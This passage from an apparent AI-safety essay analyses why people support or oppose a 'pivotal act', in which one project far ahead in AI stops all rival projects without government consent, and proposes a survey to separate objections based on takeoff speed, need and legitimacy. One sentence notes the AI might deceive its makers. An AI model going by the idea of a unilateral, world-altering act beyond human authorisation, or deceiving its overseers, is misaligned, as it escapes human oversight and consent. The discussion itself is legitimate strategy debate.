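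If this person comes to expect a gradual takeoff, they will start to oppose pivotal acts. They may sincerely cite legitimacy as the reason, saying that one group has no right to decide for everyone. But the same moral standard didn't rule out the act before their belief about takeoff changed. Only someone whose objection is absolute, or who has a much higher threshold, would have opposed the act all along.

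A single attitude to safety may also lead someone to doubt both that AI will transform the world suddenly and that a single act will save it, without either doubt causing the other. A critic who commented on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* admitted that armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but argued that heroic interventions like this are mostly not how people make complex systems safe. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding protection at many points and preventing failures from spreading.

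The critic's opponent replied that AGI is new, and that no one can tell from a general rule about complex systems whether AGI is an exception. This is a fair objection to relying on the rule alone. It also means that a person's forecast and choice of plan may both reflect the same general outlook more than specific evidence about AI.

Attitudes to government could also affect support for pivotal acts. One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suspected that some founders of the AI safety field had opposed regulation partly because they were libertarians. The reader thought many supporters of pivotal acts would admit that the plan would probably fail, but favored it because they considered regulation even less likely to work. If so, seeing governments act competently might have changed their minds without changing their beliefs about takeoff or legitimacy.

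How much people despair of aligning AI also depends on the kind of takeoff they expect. If they expect years of experiments on weaker systems, they have more reason to hope that somebody will learn to align a strong one. A gradual takeoff could therefore make a pivotal act safer to attempt but also reduce the number of people who think that anyone can or should attempt one.

### A question that would separate them

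Suppose AI will go from useful to vastly superhuman within two weeks. One project is three months ahead of everyone else, has excellent evidence that its AI is aligned, and can stop all dangerous projects without killing anybody. No government could understand the situation and respond in time. Should the project stop them?

People who gave up on pivotal acts because they doubted that a project could carry one out, or would need to, should say yes, since the example removes their objections. Those who have lost hope of solving alignment may also say yes, but object that the example assumes it is solved. If someone still says no, or insists on consent that the project can't get in two weeks, legitimacy matters to them independently of their beliefs about takeoff.

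One reader who defended gradualist researchers in the comments on *AGI Ruin* agreed with Scott Alexander that a project that was far ahead should act. But the reader thought such a lead unlikely, and did not much fault researchers for spending little time on it. This reader's objection to planning around a pivotal act evidently came from the forecast of gradual takeoff rather than from concerns about legitimacy.

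Another participant questioned whether researchers considered it so unlikely, since Christiano had put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. The reader answered that Christiano's doubling test counts as fast some takeoffs that wouldn't give any project such an advantage. That is right, but the reader also thought researchers in one survey had given a 10% chance to scenarios where a pivotal act was possible, and even that seems high enough to justify some preparation.

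People who assume the same takeoff speed can still disagree, though someone else in the discussion thought they hardly did, which may have been true of those taking part. For example, people who all expect a fast takeoff can disagree about whether anyone could align the AI. Critch would also have a reason to hesitate, because the AI might be deceiving its makers.

We could learn more from a survey that changes one condition at a time. If people who reject the act in a gradual takeoff accept it once the project has an unbeatable lead, their main objection was that the project lacked the capacity to carry it out. If they accept it only after hearing that the world's governments have failed to contain several dangerous AIs, their main objection was that the act wasn't needed. If they accept it only once elected governments authorise the project and can stop it, their main objection was that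 the project lacked legitimacy.

The survey would also need a question about whether a company should prepare for such an emergency, because someone could approve of acting during the emergency and still share Critch's objections to planning for it.
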